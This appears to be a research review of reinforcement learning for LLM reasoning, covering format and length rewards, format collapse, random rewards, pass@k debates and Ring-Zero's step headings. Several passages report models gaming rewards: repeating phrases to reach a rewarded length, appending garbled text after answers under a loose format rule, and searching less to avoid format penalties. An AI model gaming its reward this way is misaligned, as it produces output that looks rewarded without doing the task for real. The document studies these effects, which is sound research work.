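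Around step 150, the model began searching much less, apparently in response to this, while its reward kept rising. Zhou and colleagues think it may have been avoiding format errors, even though this meant answering with too little information. After step 200, when its formatting was more reliable, it began to search more again, and the reward rose faster. A further penalty for each error would give the model a stronger incentive to search less and make that habit harder to unlearn. The penalized model's shorter contexts fit this account but don't prove it. The comparison also changed both the lost point and the early end to the turn, so it can't show which did the harm.

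### A rule about where to stop

Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stricter format rule rescued the training of Ring-Zero. They compared two rules on their smaller model, with 104 billion parameters. The loose rule required only a pair of think tags around the reasoning. The strict rule also required a pair of answer tags after the think tags, and then the marker that ends the response.

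With the loose rule, responses rapidly became longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read them and found that the model was adding garbled text after its answer and never properly stopping. The strict rule ended this, and they used it in every later stage of training.

Under the loose rule, garbled text after the answer could not lower the model's score. The first stage of Ring-Zero's training may also have encouraged such text. In that stage, the update summed the contributions of all tokens without dividing by response length, which Tang and colleagues chose to encourage longer reasoning. If a response had a positive advantage, the garbled tokens at the end received it too.

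It isn't entirely clear whether the strict rule withholds all reward from a response that never stops. Tang and colleagues define the total reward as accuracy plus format, so a correct answer in such a response would still earn a point. But they also write, when describing the comparison, that "only properly terminated rollouts receive any credit". In that case the rule works more like Hu and colleagues' parser, with the format as a condition for any reward. The two rules in the comparison also differ in whether they require answer tags, but the requirement to stop is more likely to be what fixed the failure to stop.

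These experiments don't settle whether a developer should reward the format, because they differ in too many ways, including model size, the task, and whether a badly formatted response loses a point or merely fails to earn one. What the format rule excludes seems to matter most. A rule against responses that run on after the answer loses very little, because those responses contain nothing worth keeping, but a rule that requires a box may exclude the only correct solution in a group.

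### Rewarding the format and ignoring the answer

All these rewards include correctness. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, instead trained a model on format alone. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Qwen-Math template, the same pairing that scored 26.5% in Liu and colleagues' test. Their format check uses SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, to test whether the response presents its mathematics properly, and it doesn't involve think tags. A response that passes earns 1, even if the answer is wrong.

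For about the first 15 training steps, the format-only model improved as fast as one that Xin and colleagues trained on correct answers. Those steps accounted for more than 85% of the improvement in the whole run. After that, the format-only model barely improved further, even after 100 steps.

| Training reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.7% | 50.8% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
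| Correct answer | 26.7% | 74.6% | 57.8% | 53.0% |
| Format only | 26.7% | 72.6% | 55.4% | 51.6% |
| Format and length | 33.3% | 76.8% | 60.2% | 56.8% |

Despite the stall, the format-only model finished only 1.4 points behind the one that learned from correct answers, with 91% of its gain. The proportion was almost the same with a second training set. Popular test problems may have leaked into the base model's pretraining data, so Xin and colleagues also used three tests that they consider uncontaminated. The base model averaged 5.2% on these tests, compared with 14.6% after format-only training and 16.3% after training on correct answers.

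To get past the stall, they added a reward for length. Let x be the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, and let p be the preferred fraction, normally 0.5. The length reward is

1 − (1 − x/p)² if x ≤ p

1 − 2 · ((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x > p

A response of half the maximum length gets the top score of 1. A response of a quarter of the maximum gets 0.75, one of three-quarters gets 0.5, and one of the maximum length gets −1. If the format is right, this score is added to the format reward of 1, so totals run from 0 to 2. If the format is wrong, the total can't be above zero at any length.

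All three trained models shortened their responses in the first 30 steps. The model whose reward included a length term then began writing longer responses and ended with the highest average score, even though its reward did not depend on correct answers.

The lead over training on correct answers is small, though. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the difference between 26.7% and 33.3% is two questions, which account for more than half of the lead in the average.

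The shape of the length reward also matters. When Xin and colleagues combined a correctness reward with a length reward from earlier work that simply increased with length, 52.9% of responses hit the length limit by step 54, and accuracy fell substantially. Even with their own length reward, the model sometimes repeated phrases, apparently to reach a length that earned more reward.

### What early gains measure

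Xin and colleagues compare the base model to a good student with bad exam habits. A model that learns only to present its answers properly can improve almost as much as one that learns from correct answers, so a steep rise in accuracy early in training is weak evidence that the model has begun to reason better.

One of their other tests allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain is presentation. It measures both correct answers and correct format on MATH-500, this time sampling with some randomness instead of always taking the most probable token:

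| Model | Correct answer | Correct format | Correct answers per well-formatted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.7% | 87.3% | 71% |
| After format-only training | 70.1% | 96.3% | 73% |
| After training on correct answers | 74.0% | 95.0% | 78% |

The last column divides the first figure by the second, which assumes that an answer counts as correct only if its format is right. On that assumption, format-only training hardly changed the share of readable answers that were correct, while training on correct answers raised it by about seven points. If that share had stayed at the base model's level, better formatting alone would have raised accuracy from 61.7% to about 67%, a little under half of the actual gain.

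That is well short of 85%, partly because the baseline changed. The base model scored 50.8% on MATH-500 when it always took the most probable token, but 61.7% with random sampling. Format-only training therefore appears to add 22 points with the first method and 8 with the second. As with Liu and colleagues' templates, much of the apparent gain depends on how far the chosen setup lowers the base model's score.

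The formatting gain didn't require reinforcement learning either. Xin and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on its own well-formatted responses, without checking the answers, and reached 71.3% accuracy. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions from the dataset, which the model hadn't written itself, lowered accuracy to 51.3%.

These results come mostly from Qwen models with strong mathematical pretraining, and Xin and colleagues expect their method to help little when the base model is weak. Gains in other models can be harder to attribute to formatting. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B on correctness alone and compared it with its base model at up to 128 attempts per question. Even a base model that only sometimes formats its answers correctly should produce some readable ones in that many attempts. Yet the trained model stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead on two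 competition tests, which suggests that it had learned more than formatting.

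## How training comes to favour one format over the others

Researchers built the formats described in the last section into the prompt, the parser or the reward. Often, though, a base model already writes its solutions in several formats, and the grader accepts all of them. Rewarding only the final answer can still push the model toward one format, because some lead to correct answers more often than others.

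### Two formats and one reward

Suppose a model answers every question in either format A or format B, and is correct with probability p_A or p_B. It picks A with probability π, which depends on one adjustable number z:

π = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This makes z the log-odds of A, or ln(π / (1 − π)). The expected reward is

J = π · p_A + (1 − π) · p_B

and its gradient is

dJ/dz = π(1 − π)(p_A − p_B)

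Training moves toward the more accurate format, even if that format starts out rarer, because the sign of p_A − p_B sets the direction of change. The factor π(1 − π) makes this change slow when either format is rare.

For illustration, let A be right 50% of the time and B 30%, and let A start at 28%. With a learning rate of 1, the first step of ordinary gradient ascent adds 0.28 × 0.72 × 0.2, or about 0.04, to z. If we treat the steps as continuous, the number needed to go from π₀ to π₁ is

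t = (F(π₁) − F(π₀)) / (p_A − p_B), where F(π) = 2 ln(π/(1 − π)) + 1/(1 − π) − 1/π

F(0.95) is 24.84 and F(0.28) is −4.07, so A takes about 145 steps to go from 28% to 95%. It matches B after 20 steps, and going from 90% to 95% takes 58.

A natural policy gradient, which corrects for how much each change in z alters the probabilities, cancels the factor π(1 − π). The log-odds then grow by p_A − p_B at every step, and A reaches 95% in about 19 steps. The difference between the two rules is much larger for a rare format:

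| Starting share of A | Steps to 95%, ordinary gradient | Steps to 95%, log-odds rule |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 145 | 19 |
| 1% | 665 | 38 |
| 0.1% | 5,188 | 49 |
| 0% | Never | Never |

Real training probably falls between the two. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is a little under 0.5 here, so it would roughly halve the 145 steps. Common optimizers also enlarge small gradients. Under either rule, any lasting difference in accuracy, however small, eventually leaves the model with one format.

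If the formats are equally accurate, the expected gradient is zero, but sampling noise still moves z up and down. The noise shrinks as either format becomes rare, so a model that has drifted into using one format almost every time can stay that way for a long time.

### A format that training never samples

The training algorithm can't compute J, so it estimates the gradient from rollouts. A rollout in format A contributes its advantage times (1 − π), and one in format B contributes its advantage times −π. Because the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, the total simplifies to

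change in z ∝ sum of the advantages of the rollouts in format A

If no rollout uses A, this sum is zero and z doesn't change, even if A would solve every question. A format with a probability of one in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 rollouts.

In a real network the formats share weights, so reinforcing one can change the probability of another. This is probably why the closing think tag appeared in a hybrid model's non-thinking mode.

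A more direct remedy for a format that never appears is to change what the model samples. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) introduces Ctrl-R, a method that steers rollouts toward listed phrases such as "working backwards" or "look for a pattern". For each possible next token, the software multiplies the model's own probability by γ, an estimate of the chance that one of the phrases will appear later if the response continues with that token:

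μ(token) ∝ π_old(token) · γ(phrase appears | text so far, token)

Calculating γ with the language model itself would take too much compute, so the researchers fit a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to the language model's output. The steering stops once a phrase appears.

Steering changes how likely the model is to write each rollout. The standard correction weights each one by w, its probability under the unsteered model divided by its probability under the steered one. Ctrl-R uses w^β instead. A rollout with w = 0.001 has a weight of 0.001 when β = 1 but about 0.25 when β = 0.2, so the model learns much more from unusual text with the lower β.

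Two Qwen3 base models first received 960 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, then continued to step 1,600 under several different methods. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 56.3% with Ctrl-R at β = 0.2 and 54.9% with continued ordinary training. The 1.7B model averaged 33.9% and 32.6% respectively, but with β at 0 or 1 it did slightly worse than with ordinary training. The gains at β = 0.2 are small, and they are less certain because each score comes from the best checkpoint.

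In the reward-shaping run used for comparison, a correct answer earned a bonus if the response contained a target phrase. Phrases about working backwards or imagining alternatives almost never appeared, so they almost never earned the bonus and stayed rare. Phrases about overthinking were already more common, and the bonus made them much more frequent without improving accuracy much. Ctrl-R did make some of the rare phrases more common, but someone has to list the phrases in advance, so it can't discover a format that nobody has thought of.

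### Three formats from known data

Testing the two-format model requires knowing which formats a base model learned in pretraining. Developers seldom publish enough about their data to tell, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. In most runs the data contained mathematical documents and code, plus some combination of three sets of worked solutions:

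| Dataset | Format of a solution | How the researchers recognized it |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | A Python function with the question copied at the top | The function's name, which is always the same |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | Python code between tags, then a boxed answer | The code tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | Ordinary prose with a boxed answer | Neither kind of code |

The models were then trained on GSM8K, mostly with PPO, and rewarded only for correct answers. The grader ran the code if there was any and read the boxed answer if there wasn't, so all three formats could earn the reward. Because neither the grader nor a format reward required a particular format, the experiment can show which one training favours. The formats differ in method as well as layout, though, since a Python function leaves the arithmetic to the computer.

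The 150M model that had seen all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the training questions, which is also when its accuracy rose most. In another run, the pretraining data contained one copy of TinyGSM and four of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of the model's solutions used OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% used TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's still took over within the first pass. The two-format model predicts this takeover as long as TinyGSM's format is more accurate.

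Collapse to one format makes the model less likely to solve questions that suit the other. Suppose B solves a question 10% of the time and A never does. If the model uses B for 72% of its responses, each attempt succeeds 7.2% of the time, and 64 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success. If B's share falls to 5%, that chance drops to 27%. In the run with all three datasets, Zhao and colleagues found that pass@64 declined toward the end of training, even though single-attempt accuracy had risen and the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts had improved by about 5%.

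Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration. Each round samples 64 solutions per question from the latest model, keeps the distinct correct ones and fine-tunes the original base model on them. This moved the 150M models only slightly toward TinyGSM's format. They think this is because every round restarts from the base model.

Filtering alone would probably be slow too. Keeping only correct solutions multiplies the odds of A by p_A/p_B, which is 5/3 with the illustrative numbers. A's share therefore rises from 28% to 39% after one round and to 64% after three, the number of rounds Zhao and colleagues ran.

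### What the two-format model misses

Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 data made training converge on that dataset's format instead, even though the base model started with a similar mix of formats and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate on the test questions. The model ended up less accurate than in the earlier run. Training with GRPO converged on the same format.

Memorization may explain why training favoured a format that was less accurate on the test questions. Zhao and colleagues measured each format's accuracy on those questions, but the gradient depends on accuracy on the training questions. The model had already seen OpenMathInstruct1, which was built partly from GSM8K's training set, eight times. If it had memorized many of those solutions, their format could have earned more reward in training despite being less accurate on new questions. Comparing the formats' accuracy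 on the training questions would test this.

The 1B models contradict the simple theory more clearly. After pretraining on all three datasets, the 1B model wrote prose less often than either code format and was most accurate in TinyGSM's format, yet subsequent training made prose dominant. With only TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the 1B model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's code, whereas the 150M model had converged on TinyGSM's. In both cases, the larger model finished with higher accuracy than the smaller one.

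The two-format model holds p_A and p_B fixed, but training also improves the language model's accuracy within each format. If accuracy in prose rises fast enough, p_A − p_B changes sign before the initially better code format becomes dominant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in natural language, while the smaller one relies on simpler, more predictable code. Accuracy at the start may therefore be a poor guide to which format training will favour. The two-format equation also would not produce the abrupt switch seen in one GRPO run, where the model's output seemed about to settle on prose but then changed to TinyGSM's format, with a temporary drop in accuracy.

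The KL penalty had a larger effect than the model predicts as well. With a penalty of strength λ that pulls the format choice back toward its starting value z₀, the optimum is

z* = z₀ + (p_A − p_B) / λ

With the illustrative 20-point gap, λ = 0.01 adds 20 to the log-odds against format B, which leaves it with almost no probability. Format B would keep even 10% only if the gap were about 3 points. In the PPO run with all three datasets, however, raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose solutions. Single-attempt accuracy finished about the same, and pass@64 no longer declined. Removing the penalty had much the same result as setting it to 0.001.

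Two formats can be about equally accurate on some questions even when their average accuracies differ, and on those questions even a weak penalty would preserve the original mix of formats. The real penalty also covers every token in a response, while the formula covers only the choice of format. How the software applies the penalty matters too. With GRPO, the model collapsed to TinyGSM's format even with the penalty set to 0.01, perhaps because that implementation puts the penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

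Training also standardized details that could not affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone and followed the style of its Python functions during PPO. The model increasingly copied the question at the top and left out other comments. It also settled on one of the two types of quotation mark it had been using around the copied question. Python runs the same with either type, so p_A − p_B should be zero for this choice. The type that won out may have been more common in solutions that were correct for other reasons, or it may have spread through the random drift described above. A uniform format after training is therefore weak evidence that the format was useful.

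### Different formats for different questions

A model can use different formats for different kinds of problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely much on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model receives a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In inversion problems, it receives the result and has to find the starting number.

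Each fine-tuning solution used one of two layouts. Forward solutions go through the operations in order, with lines that begin "Apply Step 1". Backward solutions undo them from last to first, with lines that begin "Undo Step 3". Either layout works for both evaluation and inversion problems, but forward is simpler for evaluation and backward for inversion, because the other layout leaves an equation to solve at the end.

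Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on forward solutions, backward solutions and a random mixture, always with problems of two to five operations. They then trained each model with GRPO on correct answers. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine operations:

| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
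| Then GRPO on 2–5 operations | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| Then GRPO on 6–9 operations | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

Before GRPO, the forward-only model solved 97.1% of evaluation problems but only 10.7% of inversion problems. The backward-only model solved 11.9% of evaluation problems and 38.9% of inversion problems. If the mixed model could learn only one overall preference, then under the two-format equation it would come to favor forward solutions, which average about 54% accuracy across the two problem types, against 25% for backward solutions. It would finish near the forward-only model's accuracy.

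In about 40 training steps, the model learned to use forward solutions for evaluation problems and backward solutions for inversion problems. The equation still works if each type of problem has its own z. Forward solutions then lead by 85 points on evaluation and trail by 28 points on inversion, so the two values of z move in opposite directions. In *Echo Chamber*, the training questions were all grade-school word problems, and one format may have been best for nearly all of them.

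The choice of questions can change how often a format appears. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 75% or 90% of the GRPO problems evaluation problems, the share of forward solutions rose to match. The model was still choosing a format by problem type, but someone who counted only the formats might conclude that training had given it a general preference for forward reasoning.

Training improved more than the choice of strategy. The backward-only model had no alternative to choose, yet its accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0% after GRPO on the harder problems. Training on problems as easy as those in fine-tuning gave no such improvement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a new strategy appear. Similarly, in a further test, models learned to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if their fine-tuning data had included chains of two.

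### Longer wrong answers

GRPO can also favor a format for its length. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO averages over response length, so longer responses get a weaker push per token if they are correct and a weaker penalty per token if they are wrong. Training therefore favors brevity among correct responses and length among wrong ones.

For the choice between two formats, the gradient becomes proportional to the difference in average advantage per token. If length has nothing to do with correctness within either format, the more accurate format still gains. But suppose both are 50% accurate, with advantages of +1 and −1. Format A takes 100 tokens when it is right and 400 when it is wrong, while B always takes 200. A's average is

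½ × (1/100 − 1/400) = 0.00375

while B's is zero. A becomes more common only because its failures are long. A layout with rambling wrong answers, perhaps because the model keeps adding steps when it is stuck, could spread in this way without any gain in accuracy.

Liu and colleagues removed the bias by dividing by a constant instead of the response length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. They compared this version, Dr. GRPO, with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses grew longer with both at first, and with ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this later growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test problems.

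Some implementations of PPO have the same bias as GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source ones, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it.

This bias can't account for all of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. On 500 MATH questions, its correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for its base model. Wrong responses grew by about the same factor, from 1,039 to 8,206. The bias favours shorter correct responses, so something else must have lengthened them. R1-Zero also solved harder questions, which need longer solutions, and longer reasoning may have produced more correct answers.

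### Reweighting or invention

In all the format choices so far, the base model could already write in the format that training selected. Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards can do more than make existing behaviors more or less likely. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote reflective phrases, which is evidence that training only changes how often such wording appears. Liu and colleagues searched for 15 expressions, cross-checked the matches with GPT-4o-mini, and found self-reflection in nearly all the other base models they tested too. The wording differed between model families, with Llama models often writing "think again", for example, and DeepSeek models never writing "verify again".

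Such counts can't show whether training taught the models to use these phrases better. Liu and colleagues also sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question on which the model sometimes reflected. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. The comparison could understate how much reflection helps if the model mostly reflects after it has run into trouble.

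Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They made similar comparisons for code and visual problems. The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

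Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, the base model answered 25 questions correctly in some, but less than 5%, of its attempts, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. They also found that the base model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could. A model fine-tuned on reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every k, which suggests that the test can detect new abilities.

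One would expect the crossover if training makes a model concentrate on fewer approaches, as in the example of a question that only format B can solve. But a general loss of variety isn't the whole cause. When Yue and colleagues sampled more randomly from the trained model to match the base model's variety, the trained model still fell behind. A small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower, whereas Zhao and colleagues' stronger penalty had preserved pass@64.

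Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning, because it assigned that reasoning low perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. This evidence is weaker, partly because it comes from only two problems. A single decisive step can also have little effect on the average. If the base model gave one token in a 1,000-token response a probability of one in a million, that token would raise the perplexity by only 1.4%.

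The crossover doesn't always happen. The Mistral model in the last section was still well ahead of its base model after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

### Rewards from a coin toss

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, even a meaningless reward might sometimes help. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by giving rewards at random. They prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness, so any improvement must come from what the model and the prompt already contain, combined with chance.

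Researchers applied random and correct rewards to checkpoints from different stages of the training of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The task was synthetic grade-school arithmetic, so the model was unlikely to have memorized the test questions.

| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | — | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
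| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | — | 26.8 points |

The last figure comes from very uneven results. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others gained little or nothing. The average gain also varied from −11.8 to +26.8 points across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, and exceeded 10 points at only three.

The two-format model suggests how random rewards could change accuracy. All formats earn the same reward on average, so the language model's preference among them drifts. Accuracy rises if the preference drifts toward a format that gives more correct answers, and falls if it drifts the other way. A later checkpoint would have more to gain because mid-training adds more useful ways of answering.

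An experiment by Mao and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced the question with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised accuracy on real questions from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction specifies an answer format, so part of the gain may come from formatting answers more reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that the cause could be as superficial as a better decoding strategy.

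However, drift among existing formats can't explain everything that correct rewards do. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3, so most of the gain there depended on information about which answers were right.

### Solutions beyond the base model's samples

The best evidence for invention comes from a task where researchers can check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters. One rule might let it replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The pretraining data contained long chains of these single-rule steps and of their reverses. In the new task, the model had to reduce a string to a given letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward if the last letter was right and the steps were properly laid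 out, but the grader did not check whether each step followed the rules.

On the harder problems, applying one rule per step exceeded the token limit, so a model had to use shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved nothing even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO on only the three easier levels, the model solved some of these problems within 16 attempts.

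Abdulsalam and colleagues found that early in training, successful responses consisted mostly of single-rule steps. Valid shortcuts that combined several steps in sequence began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and became more common than single steps by about 12,500. Later, the model mostly reused shortcuts it had already found.

Fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses improved it faster at first but then stalled. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, because a correct response can contain a bad step, and fine-tuning copies the whole response. GRPO also learns from the wrong responses. If n of the G responses to a question are correct, and a particular shortcut appears in k⁺ of the correct ones and k⁻ of the wrong ones, its total advantage is proportional to

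k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Training therefore makes an invalid shortcut less likely when it appears in a few correct responses but many wrong ones. As in the two-format model, the change depends on a sum of advantages, but here the sum is over responses that contain a particular step rather than responses that use a particular format.

Results from made-up grammars may not carry over to ordinary language models, so Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO on problems that included some too long for that method. On four levels of over-long problems, with 40 circuits each, the GRPO-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid shortcut, and the shortcuts included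 one type that neither the fine-tuning examples nor the GRPO problems had required. But Qwen's pretraining surely included some logic, so this experiment can't show that the shortcuts were entirely new to the model.

These results are compatible with reweighting if it acts on steps as well as whole solutions, because making the base model's existing steps more likely can produce complete solutions that it almost never samples. Suppose a hard problem needs three shortcuts and the base model takes each with a probability of 2%. It would solve the problem 8 times in a million attempts, and 1,024 attempts would produce a success less than 1% of the time. On an easier problem that needs only one shortcut, 16 attempts would produce a success 28% of the time, so training can reinforce the shortcut there. Once each shortcut's probability reaches 80%, the model would solve the hard problem about half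 the time on a single attempt.

The base model still has to supply suitable parts. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their pretraining data contained several reductions in a row. When these chains were rare, GRPO never reliably produced shortcuts, even if the data contained as many reductions overall as in a run where it did produce them reliably.

The two sides also tested models under different conditions. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response, so a base model could often solve a problem with its usual method, given enough attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues set a limit that ruled out the usual method, but included problems easy enough for the model to earn a reward. Training may produce more new methods when existing ones can't earn the reward and the model can learn the missing steps on easier problems.

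## Numbered steps and section headings in long reasoning

Researchers who train a base model on made-up grammars and arithmetic can know exactly what it has seen. No one has that control over a very large model, so it is harder to show that such a model developed a format by itself. The main example is Ring-Zero, the trillion-parameter zero-RL model from Tang and colleagues. They report that its step headings and intermediate summaries appeared spontaneously.

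### The training run

The base model, Ling-2.5-1T-Base, uses 63 billion of its parameters per token. In the first stage of RL, it wrote 16 responses to each question. The length limit doubled every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000, and a KL penalty kept the model close to a recent copy of itself. For the accuracy part of the reward, a program at first checked answers by fixed rules. Answers to the later, harder questions could take many valid forms, so another language model compared them with the reference answer.

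By the end of this stage, the responses were very long and repetitive. Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original base model on trimmed responses from the trained model, a process they call self-distillation. To make this data, they sampled several responses to each question, kept the shortest correct one, and had the trained model cut any passages it flagged as redundant. A second stage of RL started from the fine-tuned model and dropped the KL penalty, and a third taught the model three levels of effort.

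| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RL | 89.1% | 84.2% | 59.3% |
| Self-distillation | 92.3% | 88.1% | 63.8% |
| Second RL | 93.5% | 92.5% | 72.7% |

Self-distillation makes it harder to tell where a format came from, because it discards the first-stage weights, and the later models learned their layout partly by imitating edited responses. Only first-stage responses can show what RL produced directly from the base model, and Tang and colleagues don't say which stage their published examples come from.

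### A curve that rises and levels off

Tang and colleagues also used the run to address the dispute over whether training reweights existing solutions or invents new ones. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They infer a "discovery" phase, when the model finds new ways to solve problems, followed by a "sharpening" phase, when it learns to use them reliably.

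However, one steady process could produce both curves. Suppose training raises the log-odds of solving a particular problem at a constant rate, and the model starts with a 0.01% chance per attempt. It takes about as long to get from there to 1% as from 1% to 50%:

| Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | Practically 100% |

Pass@1024 improves almost entirely in the first half of training and pass@1 almost entirely in the second, even though the training procedure stays the same throughout.

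The rise suggests that training made some problems solvable within about a thousand attempts. Part of the rise may come from the growing length limit, since a model that has learned to finish within 4,000 tokens has little chance on a problem that needs 10,000. But the curve can't show whether the solutions contained anything new, something Abdulsalam and colleagues could check in their made-up grammar.

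Tang and colleagues mean something fairly modest by discovery. They describe the new reasoning patterns as "dormant" in the base model and say that its pretrained knowledge sets "a rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve. They don't plot the frequency of headings alongside the curve, so we can't tell from it whether the markers appeared during the supposed discovery phase.

### A response in eight steps

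One of the published responses derives a joint moment generating function, a formula that summarizes the probabilities of two random variables, X and Y. The problem gives the probability that X = i and Y = k as

(1 − α)(β − α) · αⁱ · β^(k−i−1), for 0 ≤ k ≤ i

The response has eight steps, each with a heading that describes its purpose, and the paper prints five of them. Step 2 begins from an "observation from Step 1", that the exponent of β is always negative, and rewrites the formula. Step 3 confirms that the probabilities add up to 1. Step 7 sets s and t to zero in the derived function, where it must equal 1, and Step 8 checks it against the distributions of X and Y separately. The final answer is correct:

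M(s, t) = (1 − α)(β − α) / [(1 − α·e^(s+t)) · (β − α·e^s)]

The layout varies between examples. Some responses number their headings without the word "step", as in "12. Cross-Check with Known Values", and one printed extract has no headings.

### Attention and planning

Tang and colleagues think the markers help the model organize its attention over a long text. They also see the markers as a sign of "localized forward planning", meaning the model sets a purpose for the next passage before writing it.

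The eight-step response fits both ideas. Each heading becomes part of the context for the text below it, and the numbers let later steps refer back to earlier ones. But a model that had only learned how people lay out solutions would write the same thing, since textbooks also put a heading about verification before the verification itself.

Researchers could test the planning explanation by replacing a heading partway through a response and checking whether the next passage changes to match. They could test whether the markers are useful by preventing the model from writing them and measuring its accuracy. Tang and colleagues ran neither test, and they report no measurements of attention. They also don't count the markers in the base model or at any stage of training, so the claim that this structure emerged rests on selected examples.

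They call the structure an "optimal strategy", but headings could also have spread because they appeared alongside something else that helps. For example, three of the five printed steps are checks. If checking makes answers more accurate, training would reinforce the headings above those checks too.

### Where else the markers could come from

The most obvious alternative source of the headings is the phrase "reason step by step" in the prompt. Tang and colleagues present this as almost no formatting instruction, but it contains the word "step", which the headings repeat. Training the model with "show your work" instead would reveal how much the wording matters.

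The reward for tags is a less direct source of headings. It trains the model to divide its response into labeled parts, and that habit could carry over to headings even though the reward doesn't depend on them.

Pretraining could easily have supplied the format too, since worked solutions with numbered steps are common in textbooks and on the web. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the earlier Ling 2.0 models, describes pretraining on 20 trillion tokens, with the share of mathematics and code rising from 32% to 46%. The Ling team then added written-out reasoning during mid-training to "pre-activate" reasoning before RL. Tang and colleagues don't say whether Ling-2.5, the next generation, received similar data. They say its base model rarely writes step-by-step derivations, but give no figures.

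Counting step markers at successive stages of training, as Kou and colleagues did with the word "wait", would help to settle the question.

Finally, self-distillation could have made the markers much more or less common, because it kept the shortest correct response to each question. Suppose 20% of correct responses have step headings, and these are always the shortest. If a question has eight correct responses, there is an 83% chance that at least one has headings, so choosing the shortest raises the share with headings from 20% to 83%. If responses with headings are always the longest, choosing the shortest removes nearly all of them. The later editing could also have changed the layout, because the model decided which passages to cut.

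### One comparison of two sizes

Tang and colleagues regard the headings as an example of the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with more computation eventually beat hand-designed ones. Their main evidence is that the trillion-parameter model produced structured formatting and checked its own work without a hand-designed reward, while a smaller model with 104 billion parameters needed one to do either.

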